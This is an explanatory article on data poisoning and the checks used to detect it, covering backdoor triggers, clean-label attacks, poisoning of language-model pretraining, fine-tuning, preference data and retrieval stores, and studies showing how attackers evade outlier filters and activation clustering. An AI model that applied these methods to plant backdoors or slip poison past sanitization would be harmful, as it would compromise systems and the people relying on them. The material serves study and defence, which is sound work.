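# Data poisoning attacks and the checks used to find and remove poisoned data

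## How poisoned data changes a model and what a check looks for

Data poisoning means placing malicious examples in the data that a machine-learning system learns from or consults, to change how the system behaves. A poisoned example can be an image, an email, a web page, or a prompt paired with an answer. Attackers have tried this on spam filters, malware scanners, image classifiers and language models. Some checks look for examples that stand out from the rest. Others look at provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and whether it has changed since.

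Data poisoning was first studied as a question in learning theory. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li published an analysis of learning when an adversary who knows the algorithm can, with some fixed probability, replace an honest example with anything at all. The US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first attack on working software to 2006. The target was a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

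### How a few examples teach a rule

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, sometimes billions of them. Training starts from an example, say a photograph with the label "dog". The formula produces a guess, and a loss function turns the gap between guess and label into a single number. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower that number. The training software moves all the weights a little in that direction and goes on to the next batch of examples. For a batch of n examples the update is

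w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where w stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss on input xᵢ with label yᵢ, and η for the size of the step. Nothing in the procedure tests whether a label is true or who supplied it.

An attacker exploits the sum in that formula. Suppose someone adds a small coloured square to 1% of the training images and labels every one of them "dog". The other 99% contain no square, so they barely push the weights that respond to squares, and in no consistent direction. The planted images all push those weights the same way, so it matters little that clean images outnumber them by about a hundred to one. Measurements in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, are consistent with this explanation. Poisoned images produced much larger gradients (the ∇ℓ terms) than clean ones, especially early in training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*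 (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a large network can memorise outliers without losing much accuracy on everything else.

An attacker needs fewer poisoned examples if the trigger is more conspicuous. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated this tradeoff exactly for a model with a single neuron. Their attacker takes a fraction π of one class of points, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. If the model can only draw a straight boundary, the α needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a feature of its own, training turns that feature into a detector for the trigger. The required α then grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker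 needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs changes by an amount of order π², which is far too little to notice when π is small. The proof assumes that the feature points straight at the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let ordinary training find the direction, the overlap was between 60% and 95% of the maximum, and networks trained on three standard image sets showed the same gap between models with and without a learned feature. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough for some simple models.

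Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all 7. The training set also held correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training, the network classified patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never classified digits without the patch as 7.

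In the first training set, every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the shape of the digit predicted the label as well as the patch did. With clean digits included, only the patch reliably predicted the label 7. A batch of data can therefore look harmless under inspection, even after a trial training run on that batch alone, and still plant a backdoor once someone merges it with ordinary data.

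### What attackers aim at and what they plant

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks first by their aim. An availability attack lowers accuracy on all kinds of input until the system is of little use. It often requires poisoning a large share of the training data, and the drop shows up in ordinary accuracy measurements, so the owner has a fair chance of noticing.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's face or one company's files, and leaves the rest alone, so the model's overall performance figures barely change. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defending against the variant that targets a whole subpopulation of inputs.

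The third aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a visual pattern, a word or a context. In NIST's scheme, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and a later input, to set it off. With language models, the attacker doesn't always need to control the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks triggered by a person's name or by political subjects, which ordinary users type without any help from the attacker.

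The crudest poisoning attacks use wrong labels. Label flipping changes only the label, while the classic backdoor attack adds the trigger to the input and changes the label to the class the attacker wants. Anyone who looks at such an example can see that the label is wrong.

In clean-label poisoning, every planted example carries a label a human would call correct, so wrong labels no longer reveal the attack. It is often the more realistic threat because many systems get their labels from a source the attacker can't control. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus engines decide how it is labeled. *Checkerboard* (2026) explains that a picture of a dog labeled "dog" already contains genuine features the network can use to predict the label, and the trigger has to compete with them. For that reason, clean-label attacks have typically needed more poisoned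 examples or a good deal of computation to design each one. The trigger in *Checkerboard*, however, is a fixed pattern from a formula, derived without any access to the training data, and it still produced highly effective backdoors from a small share of poisoned images.

False content is the form of poisoning that suits language models. Pretraining, a model's first training on a vast body of text, uses no separate labels. The model learns to predict the next word, so the text serves as its own label, and the model learns a falsehood directly from documents that repeat it. The older terms for poisoning describe this poorly, and Fendley and colleagues found papers using the same word for different things. Some papers use "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that there is little of it.

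### Where poison enters

Pretraining is the stage most open to poisoning, because developers collect more web text than anyone can read and an attacker needs only a place to publish, with no access to the developer. Every later route requires access to some further part of the pipeline, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Later training on clean data may not remove the poison. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic in which 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the backdoor survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on entirely clean data.

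Fine-tuning is the later training of a model on smaller, chosen datasets, often thousands of prompts with example answers. Organisations tend to gather these from crowd workers or open-source collections, which are hard to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Because fine-tuning also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, poisoned data at this stage can target safety behaviour fairly precisely. Downloaded datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can also be poisoned. *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), treats both as ways to hijack coding agents. A poisoned checkpoint is strictly a case of model poisoning, because the attacker has tampered with the weights, and there may be no bad training example left to find.

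Attackers can also poison human feedback. Developers ask many people which of two answers they prefer and train the model toward the preferred kind, so a dishonest participant can submit false preferences. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which false preferences trained a model to stop refusing requests on any subject when the prompt contained a particular phrase.

With retrieval, poisoned data can influence a model's answers without any training. Many systems look up documents when a user asks a question and give both to the model, so anyone who can write to the document store can influence the answer. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may also keep a memory of earlier sessions, and a false entry there reappears whenever the agent consults that memory.

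The last route is federated learning, in which participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls one participant can poison its local data or send a malicious update. The server never sees the training examples, so it can only inspect updates, and Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers get past the usual rules for excluding bad updates by designing ones that satisfy those rules. However, most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly.

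### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An adversarial example resembles poisoning, but it is an input that someone alters after training to make the model get it wrong. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects only the output for that input. An image with a backdoor trigger may look much the same, but the trigger works because the model was trained on poisoned data. It should have little or no effect on a copy of the model trained without that data.

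Prompt injection gives a language model text that it then follows as instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In direct injection, the user types the text. In indirect injection, a third party hides it in a web page or email that the model will read for the user.

Definitions of data poisoning differ on whether it includes planting documents in a retrieval store. NIST limits the term to the training stage, so it classes what it calls "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection. The broader definition includes these documents because it covers data that a system consults as well as data it learns from. There is a practical case for including them, since a planted document may contain only a false statement and no instruction, and a defender can score and remove documents in a store much as in a training set. Repair is much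 easier in a store, though, because deleting the document stops its influence on new answers, whereas a model trained on a poisoned example remains affected until someone retrains it.

### The stages of a check

Most checks on individual examples go through the same stages, starting with an anomaly score, a number that expresses how unusual an example looks. Early work on spam filters scored a message by how much the filter's accuracy fell after training on it. Later methods use the network's representation of an example, the list of numbers a trained network uses internally to encode an input, and look for a cluster, a group of examples whose representations are closer to one another than to the rest. A provenance check can be simpler, because it only tests whether a file matches the fingerprint its publisher recorded.

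Next, the defender sets a threshold on the score and quarantines every example beyond it, keeping those examples out of training until someone clears or deletes them. Removing suspicious examples before the final training run is called data sanitization. The defender then retrains the model, because deleting an example does not undo its effect on weights that have already been trained. Finally, the defender measures the model again.

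Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the score. For all nine attacks tested in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the average loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. A defender could stop training early and remove the examples whose loss fell fastest, but no simple threshold separates the groups well, because some poisoned examples keep a high loss and, after about twenty passes, many clean examples have a low loss too. *BackdoorBench* also reports exceptions in which the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones and the backdoor still took hold. This kind of score exists only once a model has begun to learn the poison, so the defender must complete at least part of a training run before the real one.

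Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If a coloured square always appears with the label "dog", it is statistically like any other feature of dogs. Every check therefore depends on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data, such as that it is rare, tightly grouped, or the strongest single pattern in the set. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and targets that assumption. NIST advises people who propose a defence to also try hard to break it, since many defences looked powerful until they were tested this way.

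*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides defenses into those that clean the data before training, those that limit the influence of poisoned data during training, and those that examine the finished model or its inputs.

### Counting what a check catches

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. It should be compared with the rate for a clean model, which will sometimes make the mistakes the attacker wanted by chance. The rate also depends on how experimenters count successes. In the experiment that 凤凰网 reported, the attack had a success rate of 92.7% on the largest model, but the researchers drew 32 answers to each test prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the attacker's command. The success rate for a single answer could be much lower.

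Researchers can measure this rate after a clean-up because they planted the trigger themselves. The owner of a real dataset does not know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, and has to rely on accuracy on clean inputs, which a good backdoor barely changes.

Two rates measure how well a check works. The detection rate, which some papers call the elimination rate or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the check flags. The false positive rate, which some papers call the sacrifice rate, is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Neither rate accounts for how rare poisoned examples are, so a check can do well on both even when most of the examples it flags are clean.

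Take a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Quarantined | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 9,998 | about 989,752 | 999,750 |
| All documents | about 10,223 | about 989,777 | 1,000,000 |

The quarantine holds about 10,200 documents, and only about 2% of them are poisoned. In general, if a fraction π of the data is poisoned, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the poisoned share of the quarantine is

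πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half the quarantined documents to be poisoned, this check could flag at most about one in 4,400 clean documents.

A defender could have people read the quarantined documents, which would take about 170 hours at a minute each. Deleting them all unread would lose 1% of the clean data, which a developer with a million documents may accept. But a check that scores unusualness disproportionately flags clean documents that really are unusual, such as texts in a minority dialect or on a rare disease. Running a second check on the quarantine, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first, would raise the poisoned share to about two thirds, but it would also release about 22 more poisoned documents. The 25 that the first check missed are already in the training set. Whether 25 are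 enough depends on the attack, but networks learn triggers easily, so a 90% detection rate protects a model less than it seems to.

The same arithmetic explains why checks tend to look better in the laboratory. If a researcher poisons 5% of a set of 50,000 images and runs the same check, it quarantines 2,250 poisoned images and 475 clean ones, so 83% of the images it flags are poisoned.

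## Spam filters and the removal of outliers

Spam filters were an easy early target because they learn from messages that anyone can send. Many filters of the early 2000s counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, and their users kept retraining them on new messages. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on one such filter, POPFile. The first padded a short spam message with random words to make it look ordinary, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, each message carried a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when a message has arrived. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the outcomes and, after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, found a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. The second attack worked but was impractical, and users could stop it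 by turning off remote images.

Both attacks were attempts to get past an already trained filter, which makes them closer to evasion than to data poisoning. In the same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to spam that a filter would then train on. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had begun to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail.

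### Making legitimate mail look like spam

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made blocked mail the purpose of the attack. A victim who keeps losing real messages will eventually switch the filter off, and then all the spam arrives. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. For each word w, SpamBayes computes a spam score

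P(w) = a / (a + b)

where a is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and b is the share of legitimate messages that do. It pulls the score towards a neutral value when a word is rare, combines the scores of the most telling words in a message, and files the message as legitimate, unsure or spam.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would label the planted emails as spam and train on them. Because the emails were in fact unwanted, the label was correct, which made this clean-label poisoning some years before the term became common. Each planted email contained a very long list of words that legitimate mail was likely to use.

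Under the formula, a few such emails are enough. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam ones has a score of 0.09. Adding 101 planted emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.52. A rarer word, such as the name of a client, that appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam goes from 0 to 0.91. Each planted email raises the score of every word it contains.

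SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when 1% of its training set consisted of planted emails built from a word list drawn from newsgroup postings, which include slang and common misspellings. However, when the planted emails made up 2% of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so even a limit on message length might have caught them. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust for that but didn't test it.

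A focused attack blocks one particular message that the attacker expects, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker plants emails containing only words they guess will be in that message. In tests, 300 planted emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, even when the guesses covered just 30% of the target's words.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

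Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a check that directly measures how much a message harms the filter when added to its training data. To score a message, the defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate, and compares their mistakes on the 50. The defender does this five times with fresh draws, averages the differences to get the anomaly score, and leaves out any message that does too much damage. The small training set helps because a single candidate makes up about 5% of it, so its effect is easy to see.

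RONI caught every dictionary-style email in a test of seven attack variants, with 15 repetitions each, and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so any threshold between those values separated attack emails from ordinary spam perfectly.

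This was a small test, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged. Zero errors in 120 messages is compatible with a false positive rate of about 2.5%, which in a mailbox of 10,000 would mean throwing out about 250 clean messages along with about 100 planted ones. RONI also scores messages one at a time, so an attacker could reduce the harm done by each email by spreading the same words over many shorter ones. The experiment doesn't show how far an attacker could take this before the attack stopped working.

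RONI did not detect the focused attack at all. The attack's emails worsen how the filter classifies one future message, and that message isn't among the 50 in the test, so training on a planted email looks no worse than training on ordinary spam. A second proposed defence reset the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all the spam into the "unsure" category, even when only 1% of the mail was poisoned.

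### Five outlier filters

RONI works best if the defender has some mail known to be clean. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on it alone. They tested five filters that need no trusted data and look only for examples unlike the others.

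Their models were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an example (in an email, the count of each word) by a weight, add up the results and choose one of two classes by the sign of the total. Write x for the features, y for the class (+1 or −1) and θ for the weights. Training minimises the hinge loss, ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θᵀx), which is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily the further an example lies on the wrong side. Each filter gives every example an anomaly score s:

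- Distance from the class centre: s = ‖x − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average of all examples labelled y.
- Position along the line between the class centres: s = |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|. This ignores every direction except the one that separates the two averages.
- Training loss: s = ℓ(θ̂; x, y), where θ̂ comes from a trial training run on the whole unfiltered dataset.
- Nearest neighbours: s = the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5.
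- Singular-value decomposition: s = ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖, where the columns of V are the few directions that account for most of the data. The score is the part of x that those directions leave unexplained.

The defender computed the scores on clean and poisoned data together, deleted the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trained on the rest. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, so these deletions would have been roughly enough to remove all the poisoned points if they had received the highest scores.

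Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, because they argue that a defence should hold up even against someone who knows all this. The attacker didn't know which of five filters the defender would use, so a single set of poisoned points had to get past all of them.

The strongest attack raised the error on Enron, a set of spam and legitimate emails, from 3% to 24% by planting about 124 emails in a training set of 4,137. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, error rose from 12% to 29%. A faster version did nearly as well, and took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find points that raised the Enron error to 17%.

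The same filters had seemed effective against attacks that were not designed to evade them. An earlier version of the strongest attack raised the error on Enron to only 10%, because the training-loss filter removed so many of its points. Flipping labels without changing the features was also much less effective.

The attacks were less effective on image data. On MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten 1s and 7s, 3% poison had no appreciable effect, and on Dogfish, which contains pictures of dogs and fish, error rose from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate with a straight boundary, but they leave the question open.

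### Why the filters fail

The filters are vulnerable because they compute their averages from the poisoned dataset. If poisoned points make up a share p of a class and sit at a distance D from the clean centre, they move the centre by pD. Poison can also rotate the line between the two centres, so that the second filter measures the wrong direction and misses the harmful one. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, an attack that recalculated the filters' centres as it placed its points raised error by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for one that treated the centres as fixed.

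At 3% poison the centres hardly move, and recalculating them gained the attacker only a few points on Enron. The two filters based on class centres failed there mostly because the region they accept is too large. If each of Enron's 5,116 features varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, small differences in thousands of words would put a typical clean email about √5,116, or 71.5, from the centre. An attacker could then place a point 71 standard deviations out in a single direction, and it would be no further from the centre than an ordinary email. Real word counts are less regular, but they leave the attacker similar room. The filter that measures position along the line between the centres restricts only one direction out of thousands.

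Distant points help the attacker because of the hinge loss. While an example is on the wrong side of the boundary, its effect on the weights is proportional to the length of x, so a few distant points can outweigh many ordinary ones. If training could instead minimise the number of mistakes, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, which for 3% is about 3 percentage points. The observed rise on Enron was about 21 percentage points. People use losses like the hinge because minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard.

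The other three filters have a different flaw: poisoned points can make one another look normal. Suppose an attacker places six identical poisoned points far from all the clean data, and the nearest-neighbour filter uses k = 5. The filter scores each point by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, which for these six is zero, the lowest possible score. It therefore keeps all six, and the 5% of the class it deletes consists of unusual clean examples. Five identical points would not be enough, because each would have only four others at distance zero and its fifth-nearest neighbour would be a distant clean point.

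Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The defender could raise k above the number of poisoned points, but doesn't know that number, and a large k makes any small, genuine group of similar emails look suspicious.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker loses no influence by bunching poisoned points together. If an attacker can produce certain weights with some number of poisoned points, the attacker can produce the same weights with at most that many points placed at only two locations, one for each class. The proof assumes that the accepted region is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. It also allows fractional copies of a point.

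Bunching defeats the singular-value filter in a similar way. A large enough group of points in one place becomes one of the main directions of the data, so V includes that direction and leaves little of each point unexplained. (Later filters apply singular-value methods to a network's learned representations, and later attackers have adapted to those too.) The training-loss filter has the same weakness because its trial run can reduce the loss on a whole group by fitting a single location. To make this more reliable, the attacker first picks a bad set of weights that still fits most of the clean data, then uses only poisoned points with low loss under those weights. If the attack works, the trained model ends up close to the bad weights, so the poisoned points have low loss under it too.

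The five filters differed in usefulness. Removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters would not have helped the attacker. The filter on distance from the class centre was essential, because a few points can do unlimited damage if their distance is not limited. The filter on the line between the centres reduced the error by a few percentage points. The training-loss filter did best when the attacker had guessed wrong about the defender's training. It cut the damage considerably when the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or made a single pass through the data instead of training to the optimum. In those cases, the attacks stayed effective against the other filters.

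A defender might also try stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that normally stops a model from depending too much on any one example. With the centre-distance filter, this generally increased the error, because the model was less able to fit the clean and poisoned examples at the same time and fit the clean ones less well.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better detector of unrealistic examples would solve the problem, because an attacker can sometimes shift the data's averages even when the defender has a perfect model of the clean data. A filter could instead use information outside the features, such as when each example arrived. Cretu and colleagues used arrival times in 2008, in the work that Koh and colleagues credit for the term "data sanitization". They assumed that an attack would be confined to a fairly short period.

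### A ceiling on the damage

Beating five filters on two text datasets doesn't show that filtering must fail. A year earlier the same researchers had calculated how much damage any attack could do once a filter was in place. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a defender who deletes everything outside a fixed region F and then trains on what is left. The attacker may put poisoned points, equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data, anywhere inside F. Leaving out regularisation, define for any weights θ

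U(θ) = L_clean(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum taken over all (x, y) in F

where L_clean is the average loss on the clean data. U(θ) is the highest total loss those weights could have, because it puts every poisoned point where θ does worst.

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the mixed data. The trained model's total loss is therefore no higher than the total loss of θ, which is at most U(θ). Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean part alone is also at most U(θ). This is true for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that makes U smallest and use that value of U as the ceiling, without having to list the possible attacks.

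Steinhardt and colleagues used a filter that combined a point's distance from its class centre with its position along the line between the centres. With it, they certified that error would stay below about 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, even with 30% poison. IMDB had no comparable protection, and their attack raised its error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison. In the 2018 experiments, the datasets with good certificates were also the ones that resisted attack.

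The certificates depend on several assumptions, and the most fragile is that F stays fixed, as it does when the filter's centres come from clean data. A real defender would have to estimate the centres from poisoned data. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested this with 30% poison, an attack raised the MNIST-1-7 error to about 40%. The ceiling of 7% no longer applied because the poison had moved the filter.

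The calculation also assumes that loss on the clean training data is a good guide to loss on new data, which requires a large enough dataset and a model that doesn't overfit. It assumes that unusual clean examples have little effect on the model, so the outlier filter can delete them without harm. That is plausible for odd-looking digits but less so for a rare kind of email that the spam filter needs to handle. The calculation also needs a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl with no separate low points, so training reaches the true minimum and the defender can find the smallest U.

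Computing U requires the clean data. Someone who has a clean dataset can use the method to find out how well a filter would protect that kind of data, but the owner of a suspicious dataset can't use it to certify that dataset. The ceiling also covers only average loss on ordinary inputs, so a model could stay below it and still have a backdoor.

### Poisoned regression models

More recent work has found similar weaknesses in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as an interest rate or a house price, instead of a class. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) presents an attack that can be adjusted to balance damage against concealment. When the setting α is 1, the attacker tries only to raise the model's error. Lower values add a growing penalty for points that fall outside a band around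 the line a clean model would fit. The attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses.

Tests of the attack used four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors and fits again. SEVER uses a singular-value decomposition to find examples with unusual gradients, and Huber regression gives large errors less weight. All three are based on the assumption that poisoned points fit badly. When the attacker prioritised concealment (α = 0.1), most defences left the model with a higher error than it had with no defence. In an illustration with artificial data, TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones.

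Some of this harm probably comes from the experiment's setup. Because the attacks poisoned up to 45% of the data, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that reject a fixed number of points to discard 40% of the data, however much was actually poisoned. A defender who expected 3% poison would discard much less. The stealthiest attacks also did less damage to an undefended model than the aggressive ones. Poison shares of 20% or more may be realistic in some settings. In the paper's example, a company buys all its industrial sensors from one supplier, so an attacker who can compromise one sensor can often compromise many with little extra effort.

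When enough of the data is poisoned, the fitted line moves so far towards the poisoned points that the clean points have larger errors, and TRIM starts to delete the clean points instead. In the artificial example, this happened at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points.

The proposed replacement, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean μ* and a variance

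σ*² = β⁻¹ + xᵀΣx

The term β⁻¹ is the estimated noise in the data, and xᵀΣx is the uncertainty about the weights, whose covariance is Σ. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data raises the noise estimate, so the band of acceptable values widens as contamination grows. BayesClean rejects points outside this band, and the defender doesn't have to guess how many are poisoned or supply any trusted data. The published settings reject points beyond 1.5 standard deviations and flag those beyond 0.5 for inspection, but in the experiments the flagged points were removed too. With normally distributed errors, about 62% of clean points lie more than half a standard deviation from the mean, so the method probably discards a lot of good data. A straight line can tolerate this loss better than most models, since the points near it are enough to determine its position.

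BayesClean did better than most other defences, including against stealthy attacks, once poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data, and was competitive below that. Its main competitor, DUTI, which compares the training data with a small trusted set, did well except on house prices, where the trusted set contained only eight houses. On small neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but the defences as a group did worse there and often left the model less accurate than it would have been with no defence.

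Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report no attack designed against BayesClean. An attacker who knew the rule could try to keep every poisoned point inside the band, or to widen the band first. Until someone tests this, BayesClean's results are comparable to those of the older filters before Koh and colleagues attacked them.

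## Backdoored images and filters that look for clusters

The attacks on spam filters made them misclassify ordinary mail, so a defender could hope to detect the attacks from a drop in accuracy. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs, so checks like RONI that look for such a drop miss it. To find backdoored training data, researchers instead examined the network's representations, and they did most of the early work on images.

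The standard image backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. The attacker adds a small mark to copies of some training images, gives the copies the label of a target class and mixes them into the training set. Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy, and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. In each case, the network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of marked digits, while its error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

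A second network located and classified US traffic signs. After training on poisoned photographs, it misclassified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the mark, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the original 90%. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a sticky note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

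In *BadNets*, the attacker runs the whole training process and can adjust its settings. The filters below are designed for a weaker attacker, who supplies some of the data but leaves the training to the victim.

### Why marked images end up apart

Suppose the attacker marks some trucks and labels them "deer". The network also trains on thousands of unmarked trucks with the right label, so it still has to tell trucks from deer. It can easily fit both kinds of example by keeping its truck detector and adding a detector for the mark that overrides it. Gu and colleagues found such detectors in the traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the mark was present. The mark left the other neurons' activity unchanged. The network classifies both marked trucks and real deer as "deer", but it uses different detectors to do so, and their representations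 differ as a result.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how much the mark alone affects a network's classifications. They poisoned a set of German traffic signs with 200 marked images, 0.5% of the total, all taken from one class. The trained network put 55% of marked images from every class into the target class, although only one class had carried the mark in training. When they put the mark on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network put at least 98.7% into the target class.

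In some of the papers' experiments, the marked images lie close to their true class, while in others the mark has more influence than the class, and marked images from different classes lie close together. A filter can work in either case, as long as the marked images lie away from the genuine members of the target class.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this difference into a filter that needs no trusted data. The defender works through six steps:

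1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these representations by class.
4. Reduce each one to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which rewrites the data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. Distances tell near points from far ones poorly when there are thousands of dimensions.
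5. Split each class in two with k-means. The algorithm places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
6. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even from a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge the groups.

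In the most reliable check, the defender trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. If the images are genuine, the new network should mostly assign them the labels they already have. If they are marked stop signs labelled as speed limits, it should mostly classify them as stop signs, because it has never learned the mark. The test divides the number of examples classified under their own label by the number classified under the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. Across ten classes from three datasets, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

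Checking group size takes much less computation. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while most classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A defender who is confident that poison makes up less than, for example, a fifth of any class can therefore flag groups smaller than that.

The silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The score is

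(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the examples. It is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for a cut through the middle of a single cloud. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.15 or more, but a varied class of warning signs scored 0.09 with poison and 0.09 without it.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, k-means on the network's activations put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on US traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, to test whether k-means would separate the digits instead of the poison. It still grouped 99.9% correctly. They explain that training does not require a network to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label.

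All of these tests used a lot of poison. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class, so they could not test the filter at those levels. Other researchers have planted backdoors with far less poison.

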